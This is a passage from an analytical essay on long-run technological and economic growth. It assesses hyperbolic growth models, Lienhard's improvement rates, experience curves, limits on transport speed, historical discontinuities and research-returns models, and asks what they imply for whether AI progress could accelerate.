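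Acceleration comes only from the two transitions, which made growth about 250 times and 140 times faster. If another transition brought a similar speed-up, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Hanson treated this as weak evidence of what might happen within the next century. Two transitions are very little evidence about the size of a third, and we cannot tell from the pattern what would cause it.

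In David Roodman's 2020 statistical model, as in Kremer's, growth tends to speed up as the economy gets larger, but random events such as wars and plagues can push it above or below the trend. The model therefore gives a range of possible dates for infinite output instead of a single one. Fitted to world output over the past 12,000 years, it gave a median date of 2047, though growth in recent decades has been slower than it predicts. Roodman did not take the infinity literally, but he took the result as a sign that the world economy might be much less stable than its recent steady growth suggests.

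The forecast depends on which of these descriptions an economist chooses. If growth follows a smooth hyperbolic curve, the slowdown of the past half century is a departure from a very old trend, and a return to that trend would mean faster growth soon. If growth comes in a sequence of jumps, steady growth between them is normal and could continue for a long time before the next jump.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has studied the long-run growth argument, objects that the early data are too poor to show whether growth followed a smooth hyperbola or came in a few separate jumps. In Kremer's own appendix, four sets of estimates for about AD 1 range from 133 million people to 300 million. For 4000 BC, one source gives 7 million and another 86.5 million. If the higher figure is right, population grew quickly between the start of farming and 4000 BC, then much more slowly over the next 4,000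 years, which looks more like a jump than a smooth acceleration.

Researchers made some prehistoric population estimates by multiplying the area that people lived in by the population density of modern hunter-gatherers. These estimates rise whenever people spread into new territory, even if their technology has not changed. The output figures are also partly inferred. Hanson used a series by the historian Brad De Long, who filled in missing incomes using a relationship between income and population growth from roughly 1850 to 1950, so the population and output figures are not independent evidence of the same acceleration.

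Even Kremer's main series fits the hyperbola less well before AD 1 than after it. Interpolating as before, the population doubled seven times between about 4850 BC and 1730, in roughly 1,360, 1,040, 1,120, 680, 650, 1,150 and 580 years. If each doubling had taken half as long as the one before, the seventh would have taken about 21 years. The average is about 940 years, close to Hanson's figure for farming. The run of halvings in the earlier table depends on starting at AD 1, just before an unusually slow doubling.

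Kremer points out that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide the relationship he found between population and its growth rate, because an estimate that is too low makes the growth that follows look too fast. However, his main population series seems to rest on the assumption that population rose after major inventions and then levelled off, in which case some of the apparent jumps may come from that assumption. The comparison of isolated regions does not rely on the exact course of world population over time, although its densities come partly from the same estimates.

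These replies support the link between population and invention better than they support the exact hyperbola. Average population growth rose from less than 0.001 per cent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BC to 0.037 per cent between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and 0.073 per cent between AD 1 and 1600. That rise is consistent with both a smooth hyperbola and uneven exponential growth. The figures for the farming period look more like uneven exponential growth, but the estimates are so uncertain that they could easily mislead in either direction. A date for future acceleration that depends on the exact shape of this curve, such as 2047, deserves little confidence.

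## Measured rates of improvement and the limits of transport speed

Population and output figures cannot show how quickly individual technologies improve, so researchers have to measure each technology separately. Lienhard did this for fourteen technologies and found, for example, that steam-engine efficiency doubled about every 23 years. He concluded that each technology improves at its own steady rate and that newer technologies improve faster. Later, larger datasets support the first conclusion fairly well, with many exceptions, but give much less support to the second.

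### Fourteen technologies, from clocks to circuits

Lienhard chose technologies that took many inventions to develop and had a measurable quality that engineers wanted to improve. He left out bridge length, building height and ship size because he doubted that anyone pursued size for its own sake. He also stopped following a technology once physics or materials limited it more than a lack of ingenuity did, or once a different kind of technology replaced it, as electric timekeeping replaced clockwork.

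He expressed each rate as n, the factor by which quality grows in 30 years, which is about the length of an engineer's inventive career. If quality starts at Q₀ in year t₀, then in year t it is

Q = Q₀ × n^((t − t₀)/30)

The time constant is 30 ÷ ln n, so a technology that doubles in quality every career has a time constant of 43 years. The four technologies that began before 1832 have time constants averaging about 40 years. For those that began later, he fitted the formula

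T = 40 × exp(−(t − 1832)/35.8)

where t is the year the technology began and T is its time constant in years. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for each technology.

| Technology and measure | Period | Gain per 30 years | Time constant (years) | Formula (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 45.1 | 40 |
| Steam power, efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 40 |
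| Human flight, altitude | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 31.0 | 40 |
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 48.5 | 40 |
| Drilled wells, depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 32.5 | 31 |
| Refrigeration, coldness | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 18 |
| Diving vehicles, depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 24.2 | 16 |
| Incandescent lamps, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 16.1 | 10 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 13 | 9.4 |
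| Radio, broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets, altitude | 1926–57 | 807 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–60 | 100,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Computers, bits per addition time | 1945–70 | 1 trillion | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Integrated circuits, parts per circuit | 1959–76 | 2 billion | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Land speed is Lienhard's main example of a steady rate. It grew 1.86-fold per career both before and after the 1830s, and continued at that rate even after aircraft had become much faster than anything on the ground. Lienhard suggested that engineers and the public get used to a certain pace in each field and neither demand nor accept a faster one, but that they have no such habits in new fields. He thought that from the 1830s technology "began to breed more technology", and he connected the change with industrial research laboratories and the growing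 number of trained engineers and scientists.

On this account, progress accelerates only when people move from one technology to the next. If AI followed the same pattern, it would improve very quickly but at a constant rate, and only a successor technology could improve faster.

### Extending the formula to AI

For a technology that began in 1979, the year Lienhard published, the formula gives a time constant of about eight months. He calculated that such a device would become about five million times better in a decade. If modern AI began in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest, its time constant should be 3.1 months, or about 45-fold growth a year.

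Estimates of growth in AI's algorithmic efficiency mostly range from 3-fold to 10-fold a year, which correspond to time constants of about 11 months and 5 months. The simple comparison with GPT-2 (a 700-fold gain in seven years) gives 13 months. These rates are very fast by historical standards but slower than the formula predicts. The formula is off by a factor of about two for some of the technologies it was meant to fit, so it could be compatible with the highest AI estimates but not with the lowest.

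The result also depends on when AI is taken to have begun. The time constant is 14 months if the starting point is the perceptron, an early neural network of 1958, and six and a half months if it is 1986, when researchers popularised the method now used to train neural networks. The second figure is well within the range of estimates, but the starting date is so open to choice that agreement would be weak evidence for the formula. The result also depends on how AI progress is measured, because a measure that included faster hardware would grow more quickly than algorithmic efficiency alone.

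### What the steady rates leave out

Lienhard's data on clocks show how an average over a long period can hide uneven progress. John Harrison's prizewinning sea clock of 1759 had an error of 0.143 seconds a day, and a clock at Greenwich Observatory in 1850 had an error of 0.149. Accuracy had risen far above the trend in the 18th century, then barely changed for 90 years until the trend caught up. By 1904 the best clock in Lienhard's table had an error of 0.015 seconds a day.

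The record for human altitude is even less regular. Balloonists in Paris raised it from 84 to 9,000 feet within seven weeks in 1783. Lienhard reports that little more was possible for the next century and a half, until fliers had breathing equipment. His table dates the technology from 1792, but he writes that the gain of 2.64 per career comes from the years 1923 to 1957. If the technology began in 1923, the formula predicts a time constant of about three years, a tenth of the one he measured.

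It is also unclear what counts as a single technology. The row for air speed includes balloons, propeller aircraft, jets and rocket planes, while the row for clocks stops when electricity arrives. If a technology starts improving faster, one can often say that a new technology has replaced it, which makes the claim of steady rates hard to disprove.

The choice of measure can change a calculated rate of improvement several times over. For refrigeration, Lienhard used the inverse of absolute temperature, which rises without limit as the temperature approaches absolute zero. By this measure, refrigerators improved about 3,700-fold between 1860 and 1933, with a time constant of about nine years. If he had counted degrees below room temperature, the gain would have been less than fivefold and the time constant about 48 years. There are good physical reasons for his choice, but it shows that a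 technology can appear to improve quickly partly because its measure can rise a long way. Radio frequencies and particle energies, for example, can rise many thousandfold, while the efficiency of a steam engine can never exceed 100 per cent.

The newest technologies in the table have the shortest records. The figure of 2 billion for integrated circuits is extrapolated to 30 years from only 17 years of data. The selection of technologies probably also makes the newer ones look faster. A slow technology from 1800 had time to become important by 1979, but a slow one from 1950 did not, so it was less likely to appear in a list of notable improvements. Lienhard took four of his examples from a book of world records and five from papers about modern devices.

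### Experience curves

Researchers have collected every suitable data series they could find, to avoid hand-picking examples. These collections mostly cover unit production costs, because costs are easier to compare across industries than speed or accuracy.

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost depends on experience, measured as the total number of units produced so far. If that total is x, the cost of a unit is

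c = B × x^(−w)

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w), so the cost falls by the same percentage every time. *An Airframe Production Function*, a study of aircraft manufacturing, calls the relationship both the "Minus One-third Curve" and the "Eighty Per Cent Curve". The names are equivalent, because with w at one third, each doubling brings the cost down to 79 per cent of what it was. If an aircraft costs £100,000 when the factory has built 100, it will cost about £80,000 when the factory has built 200 and £64,000 at 400.

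The usual alternative to Wright's law is Moore's law. It originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but its general form is that the cost of any technology falls exponentially with time. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. They fitted each law to the data available up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened. Wright's law did best, but only slightly better than Moore's.

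The two laws are hard to separate because production usually grows exponentially. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative output grows as e^(gt), then cost is proportional to x^(−m/g), which is Wright's law with w = m/g. Nagy and colleagues found that this relationship holds closely across their data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two laws' forecasting errors are highly correlated.

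The difference would matter to anyone trying to speed up progress, because under Wright's law building more units makes them cheaper, while under Moore's law the cost falls over time regardless of output. A good fit to Wright's law does not show that experience caused the improvement. In the 2017 paper's data on American milk, cumulative output grew by only 0.7 per cent a year while the cost fell by 2 per cent a year. Under a literal reading of Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative output cut the cost by about 83 per cent. It seems more likely that dairy farmers benefited from advances elsewhere, which would have come whether or not they produced more milk.

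Experience curves suggest one reason newer technologies often seem faster. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, estimate that each doubling of cumulative output cut costs by 21.2 per cent for space launches, 20.2 per cent for solar modules, and 15.5 per cent for shipping cotton and wheat across the Atlantic after steamships arrived. The traditional figure for aircraft is about 20 per cent. These rates are fairly similar, even though the technologies began more than a century apart.

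A small cumulative output is easier to double than a large one. If cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling, it falls by about 11 per cent a year when cumulative output doubles every two years, but by only about 1 per cent a year when doubling takes twenty years. A young industry can therefore improve faster each year than an old one even if both cut costs by the same percentage per doubling, and its yearly improvement will slow when production grows more slowly.

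### Do newer technologies improve faster?

The most direct way to check Lienhard's formula is to apply it to technologies he did not use. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives yearly changes in cost for 66 technologies. The table below compares six of them, and Terzi and Nicoli's space-launch figures, with the formula's predictions. The starting dates are for the first working device, method or practical use.

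| Technology | Began | Formula's time constant (years) | Time constant for cost (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 1947 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Hard disk | 1956 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Nuclear electricity | 1956 | 1.3 | none (cost rose) |
| Space launch | 1957 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Solar modules | 1958 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Laser diode | 1962 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| DNA sequencing | 1977 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The formula fits transistors and hard disks reasonably well, but fits energy and space launch very badly. Five of the seven technologies began between 1956 and 1962, yet their cost trends range from a rapid fall to a rise. The type of technology matters much more here than its age. The comparison is imperfect because Lienhard measured performance instead of cost, but that is unlikely to explain differences of tenfold or more.

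The full list has a similar pattern. DNA sequencing, computer hardware and laser diodes improve by far the fastest, while most of the chemicals fall in cost by 2 to 10 per cent a year. Computing and genomics are also among the newest industries on the list, so a chart of rates against starting dates would probably slope the way Lienhard found. But four of the ten technologies behind his downward curve (radio, accelerators, computers and integrated circuits) depend on electronics or electromagnetism. Without them, the time constants still fall, from 32.5 years for wells to 4.5 for rockets, though only one of the remaining six began after 1884.

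Other researchers have measured performance as well as cost. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) found that performance improved exponentially with time in all 28 fields they studied. They consider Moore's law better suited to long periods that cover many designs, and experience curves better suited to a single design in one factory. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* reports measured rates of improvement from 3 to 65 per cent a year.

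*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), the widest survey, sorts US patents into 1,757 fields and uses them to estimate rates of improvement that nobody has measured directly. The estimates range from about 2 to 229 per cent a year, and most of the fastest-improving fields are in software. Direct measurements are much scarcer. Triulzi and Magee (2020) published them for 30 fields in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*.

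The best evidence that newer technologies improve faster comes from Benson and Magee (2015), who found in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* that fields with more recent patents tend to improve faster. However, an old field can also have recent patents if it is moving quickly or being revived. None of these collections establishes that a technology improves faster because it began later, and none shows the regular shortening that Lienhard's formula requires.

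Steady rates have better support, but they are only approximate. Farmer and Lafond found that trends do sometimes break, but not so often or so badly that forecasts become useless. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes by a constant average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. If m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

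K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The first term in the last bracket comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the trend itself. With 15 past changes, the typical error after ten years is about 4.4K. Fast-improving technologies also tend to have larger shocks. For a cost that falls at a logarithmic rate of 10 per cent a year, the usual K would make a ten-year forecast wrong by a factor of about 1.5. At 50 per cent a year, it would be wrong by a factor of nearly six, though the expected improvement would be about 150-fold.

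Some technologies have also clearly changed pace. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and think Moore's law may hold only for spans of 50 years or less. Terzi and Nicoli find that costs began to fall faster for solar modules in 2006 and for space launches in 2010, the year SpaceX introduced its Falcon 9 rocket. Energy technologies as a group may be steadier. Nintil's *No great technological stagnation* quotes a 2008 study by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who found that these technologies progressed at such consistent rates that they doubted there were clear breaks between technological eras.

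### S-curves and the succession of vehicles

No technology can keep up exponential growth in speed or efficiency for ever. Many follow an S-curve, with a slow start, a rapid rise and a levelling off near some limit. In the simplest version, quality Q approaches a limit L, and its growth rate is

Q̇/Q = k × (1 − Q/L)

where k is the initial growth rate. At a tenth of the limit, growth is still 90 per cent as fast as at the start, so the curve looks almost exactly exponential. Growth is half its original rate at the halfway point and a tenth of it when Q is at 90 per cent of L. Early data therefore say little about where the limit is.

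A field can keep improving after one technology levels off if another replaces it. *The real cost of sequencing* explains the long exponential trends in computing this way, as the sum of many S-curves. Transport speed has a similar history, with fewer and more visible replacements.

Until the 18th century, travellers could go no faster than a horse or the wind could carry them. The first steam cars went no faster than a comfortable walk. According to Lienhard's figures, railway engines reached 20 miles an hour in 1808, 57 in 1839 and 112.5 in 1893. An electric train reached 130.6 in 1903. A racing car had reached 301 miles an hour by 1935, and a jet-powered car reached 614 in 1965.

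The Wright brothers' aircraft flew at 39.5 miles an hour in 1905, less than a third the speed of the fastest train. Aircraft overtook ground vehicles after the First World War, and a racing seaplane reached 407 miles an hour in 1931. Propellers become inefficient at higher speeds because their tips move faster than the aircraft and approach the speed of sound first. Jets avoid this problem, and the German Me 262 fighter flew at 585 miles an hour in 1944. The American YF-12A reached 2,070 in 1965.

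New vehicles often start out slower than the ones they later replace. Someone tracking only the fastest vehicle each year would have ignored aircraft until about 1920, even though aircraft speeds were growing much more quickly than train speeds, and would have missed the later increase altogether by tracking only trains.

Forecasters in the 1960s, among them Robert Ayres, tried to get round this by drawing an envelope curve, a smooth curve over the tops of successive S-curves. It lets a forecaster project a quantity such as speed past the limits of existing machines by assuming that something will replace them, without knowing what. But that assumption can fail. If aircraft had kept to Lienhard's tenfold gain per career after 1965, they would have reached about 20,000 miles an hour by 1995. A satellite in low orbit travels at about 17,500, so an aircraft going faster than that would have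 to push itself towards the Earth to avoid climbing away from it.

The speed record for jet aircraft has stood at 2,193 miles an hour since 1976. The land speed record rose only from 614 to 763 miles an hour between 1965 and 1997, and has not changed since. Lienhard expected ground speeds to continue rising but correctly doubted that air speeds would. He argued that aircraft were already so fast that starting, stopping and turning determined how long a trip took.

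### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Passenger speeds levelled off even earlier than speed records did. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at more than 550 miles an hour, and long-haul airliners in 2026 cruise at about the same speed.

Part of the reason is physical. Drag rises steeply as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound, about 660 miles an hour at cruising height, so airliners fly a little below it. At higher speeds, air heats the aircraft's skin, and Concorde's aluminium body could withstand the heat only up to about twice the speed of sound. Engineers can build faster aircraft, as the YF-12A showed, but they need more expensive materials and more fuel.

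Concorde showed that supersonic passenger flight was possible despite these limits. British Airways and Air France flew it from 1976 to 2003 at up to about 1,350 miles an hour. It carried only about 100 passengers across the Atlantic, using at least as much fuel as a jumbo jet carrying four times as many. Few people would pay the fares. A crash in 2000 and the fall in air travel after September 2001 made the small, ageing fleet even harder to keep running.

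Extra speed also saves less time the faster an aircraft already is. On a 3,500-mile flight at constant speed, going from 300 to 600 miles an hour saves almost six hours. Going from 600 to 1,200 saves just under three, and another doubling saves less than one and a half. If passengers spend four hours getting to and through airports, going from 600 to 1,200 shortens the whole journey by only about 30 per cent. Time on the ground has become the bottleneck, much as loading and measuring did in Ayres's machine shops.

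Regulation also limits transport speed. Because supersonic aircraft produce loud shock waves, the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. The ban and similar restrictions in other countries confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes. A US executive order in June 2025 directed the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban. Lifting it would open more routes and perhaps a larger market, but would not reduce drag or fuel use.

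As of late 2026, no airline offers supersonic flights. Boom Supersonic's small test aircraft broke the sound barrier in January 2025, but its planned airliner, Overture, has yet to fly. NASA's X-59, designed to replace the sonic boom with a quieter thump, first flew in October 2025. Supersonic passenger flight is half a century old, so these projects mainly address its economic and regulatory limits.

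When speed stops rising, engineers can still improve other things, such as cost. Rockets need roughly the same speed to reach orbit as they did in 1960, but Terzi and Nicoli calculate that the average cost of launching a kilogram has fallen from about $87,000 to $3,900, after adjusting for inflation. It fell quickly during the race to the Moon, stayed roughly level from the end of the Apollo programme until the early 1990s, and then fell again. Within a single family of rockets, each doubling of cumulative payload has cut costs by only about 6 per cent. Over the past three decades, switching to cheaper rockets has lowered costs more than improvements within each family, so replacement has been important for cost as well as for speed.

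### Sudden jumps

Replacing one technology with another can also produce an abrupt jump. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in past technologies to help judge whether one might happen in AI. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump by how many years sooner the technology reached its new level than it would have at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 a year. If a new machine takes it to 800 today, that is 100 years of progress in five years, or a jump of 95 years.

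The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years' progress, which came from 63 separate events. Many of the jumps occurred in sparse or erratic data, where a large departure from the trend is not very surprising. Only ten events produced a jump of more than a century's progress from a clear earlier trend. Four of the ten involved the speed of carrying messages, people or weapons across the Atlantic. The jumps in the transport cases vary widely in size.

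| Event | Measure | Jump (years of earlier progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus's second voyage, 1493 | Atlantic crossing speed | 1,465 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Atlantic crossing speed | 351 |
| Focke-Wulf Condor, 1938 | Atlantic crossing speed | 19 |
| Lockheed Constellation, 1945 | Atlantic crossing speed | 25 |
| Fairey Delta 2, 1956 | Air speed record | 19 |
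| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | about 500 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains why the 1919 flight was such a large jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The Wrights' first aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But aircraft lacked the range, and by the time they had it, sixteen years of steady improvement had made them about four times as fast as the liners. Crossing speed therefore jumped even though neither the speed nor the range of aircraft had.

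The R-7 crossed a similar threshold. A missile that coasts most of the way across the Atlantic has to travel at about 7,000 knots or it will fall short, so the first one to succeed was bound to be far faster than any aeroplane. Grace notes that someone comparing the trends for rockets and planes could have predicted the jump. Forecasters have a better chance of anticipating this kind of change if they track the technology approaching the threshold as well as the measure itself.

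The size of a jump also depends on which trend the researchers expected to continue. The *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which puts it 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But warship sizes had been growing roughly hyperbolically, on a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. It lost money for years, and Grace reports that apparently nobody built a larger ship for four decades. A jump can also be limited to certain uses. The first Atlantic telegraph, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for short messages, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered anything over about 1,400 words sooner.

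AI Impacts chose trends because they seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts are at best a rough upper limit on how common jumps are. Even in this sample, large and clear jumps accounted for only about 14 per cent of progress on average. It found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate in the two AI cases it examined, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet's effect on image recognition in 2012.

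Changes in the rate of progress may be more important than the jumps themselves. Grace found a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. Air speed records rose by 16 miles an hour each year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year afterwards. Maximum light intensity grew by about half a per cent a year, then by an average of 90 per cent a year for the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and Lienhard's steady rates describe only the periods between such changes.

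Most of the jumps came after 1800, a period with better records, but Grace saw no obvious increase in their frequency since then. Of the nine events since 1900 that caused clear jumps of at least ten years, seven had happened by 1960.

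## Rising research difficulty and the returns to research

A steady rate of improvement can require a rapidly growing amount of work. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Whether progress in a technology can accelerate therefore depends on how quickly research on it gets harder and on where the extra effort comes from.

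### Three meanings of "increasing returns"

Economists use the phrase "increasing returns" for several different properties of research, and a technology can have one of them without the others.

One property of ideas is that everybody can use them at the same time, as Kremer's model also assumes. The economist Paul Romer built a theory of growth around this property in 1990. Van Reenen (2017), a co-author of the study above, notes in a short brief with the same title that ideas do not run out when more people use them. A country that doubles its workers and machines can therefore double its output with the ideas it already has, and if it also finds better ideas, output more than doubles. This is a reason to expect large gains from each idea, but it has no bearing on how hard the next one will be to find.

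Cumulative technological improvement can also mean that past ideas make new ones easier to find. Recombination and machine tools both work this way to some extent. New ideas can instead become harder to find because researchers tend to find the easiest ones first, which economists call "fishing out".

The last meaning concerns the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology's performance doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Returns are increasing in this sense if r is above 1, which can be true even when every improvement takes more work than the one before. Overlooking this causes much of the confusion about whether research difficulty rules out an acceleration.

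### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed a model in 1995 that separates the effect of research effort from the effect of past discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues write its main equation as

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A and Ȧ are again the level of the technology and the yearly additions to it.
- L is research effort, for example the number of researchers.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of the yearly additions with respect to effort. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much. If it is below 1, they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work.
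- β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as the technology improves.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. Romer's model assumes this, though he considered it an empirical question. The elasticity of the additions with respect to the stock is 1 − β, so if β is above zero, the growth rate keeps falling when the number of researchers stays fixed. If β is above 1, the yearly additions also shrink.

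When β is above zero, steady growth needs ever more researchers. For the growth rate to stay constant, L^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. The first grows λ times as fast as L, and the second grows β times as fast as A, so

λ × (growth rate of L) = β × (growth rate of A)

The technology therefore grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. When effort grows at a steady rate, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so the technology doubles λ/β times for each doubling of cumulative effort. That is the definition of r, which gives

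r = λ/β

If r is 0.5, research effort has to grow by 4 per cent a year, doubling about every 17 years, to keep the technology growing by 2 per cent a year. Kremer's elasticities of 1.2 for population and 0.4 for existing technology correspond to λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, so r is 2.

### When the technology supplies the researchers

For most of history, extra researchers came from a growing population. Suppose instead that the technology does the research itself, so that L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L in the growth equation, and leaving out a constant, gives

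Ȧ/A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with A if λ > β, or equivalently if r > 1. Progress will accelerate even as research gets harder, provided that each improvement supplies more extra effort than the next one requires.

In the simplest case, λ is 1. Each time the technology doubles, the next doubling takes 2^β times as much work, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^β ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

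| r | β | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 1 | 2 times | the same |
| 1.5 | 2/3 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times |

With a fixed number of researchers, the time each doubling takes would grow as fast as the work it requires, so progress would slow in all three cases. If the first doubling takes a year and the technology supplies the researchers, the next few doublings take the following times.

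| Doubling | r = 0.5 (years) | r = 1 (years) | r = 1.5 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 | 0.79 |
| 3rd | 4 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4th | 8 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5th | 16 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Total | 31 | 5 | 3.3 |

In the last column, the time per doubling halves every three doublings. The first three take about 2.4 years, the next three 1.2 years and the three after that 0.6 years. Under the formula, infinitely many doublings would take a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 4.8 years, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

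Real technologies stop following the formula well before that date. Suppose each doubling needs at least one experiment that takes a week, however many researchers are available. From the 19th doubling onwards, the formula gives a doubling time of less than a week, so the experiment limits the pace. The technology may also approach a physical limit, which raises β, or its researchers may run short of equipment or energy, so that L no longer keeps up with A. Cunningham and colleagues point out that elasticities need not stay constant, so acceleration can sustain itself for a while and then end.

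Such limits rule out infinity but still allow a very large speed-up. In the example, the technology has already improved about 260,000-fold, or eighteen doublings, by the time the week-long experiment limits the pace. The speed-up would be far smaller if the limits arrived after two doublings, and r alone does not determine when they arrive.

If r stays at 1.5 but λ is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last instead of 0.79, so the acceleration is milder. If doubling the technology less than doubles research effort, the value r must exceed for progress to accelerate rises above 1. For example, if effort grows by only 41 per cent (a factor of the square root of 2), r has to be above 2.

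### Semiconductors, crops and medicine

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues tested Romer's assumption that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. They defined research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it, and checked whether it stays constant.

Counting researchers is difficult, so in most cases "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" divides research spending by the average income of men with a university degree. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired. This allows for some differences in talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to the total.

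"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) measures research effort on chips by adding up research spending by about 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35 per cent a year. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold.

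They compared spending on crop research with the growth of yields on American farms. In medicine, they counted new drugs approved in the United States and estimated the years of life saved as fewer people died of cancer and heart disease. Research spending on individual diseases is hard to find, so they measured effort by the number of scientific publications. The table gives their narrower counts, which include only seed research for crops and only clinical trial publications for diseases.

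| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yield | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| Cotton yield | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold |
| Wheat yield | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
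| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

In 1985, each publication of a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, it was associated with just over one year. Research productivity for cancer had risen until the mid-1980s, before this decline. For new drugs, research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered.

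New fields have evidently not been enough to make up for the growing difficulty of research. Bloom and colleagues made the same calculation for the whole American economy because new fields could keep it growing without extra research effort even if research got harder within every field, as electricity followed steam and semiconductors followed electricity. They used total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. Wladawsky-Berger (2018) quotes their summary that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

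### What these figures imply for r

Research productivity fell for both chips and corn, but the two have very different values of r. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of about 5. Each doubling of density took only about 14 per cent more effort than the one before, but there were so many doublings that research productivity still fell a long way. Bloom and colleagues similarly suggest that productivity fell quickly because the industry expanded its research so quickly.

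Crop yields grew by about 1.5 per cent a year on average, or slightly less than one doubling over the 40 years. Seed research doubled 2.5 to 4.5 times, so r, the number of yield doublings per doubling of research, was only about 0.2 to 0.3. These figures are rough because they assume steady growth and use an average for the four crops, but the gap between research growth and yield growth is much too large to come from rounding.

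An r of 5 does not mean that chips were close to a self-sustaining acceleration. Self-sustaining growth would have required each doubling of transistor density to add about 15 per cent to research effort without anyone spending more. Doubling the density did not double the number of chip researchers, or do the work of that many extra people. Firms kept growth steady by spending more.

The value of r also depends on what one measures. If each doubling of density made a chip only 41 per cent more useful, r would be about 5 for density but 2.5 for usefulness. For a technology that does its own research, the relevant measure is how much research it can do, which is why the choice of measure matters so much in estimates of r for AI.

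### The growing time needed to reach the frontier

Research may get harder partly because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge, and argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) that people can respond by studying for longer or specialising more narrowly. Longer study leaves fewer years for inventing, and narrower specialists have to work in teams.

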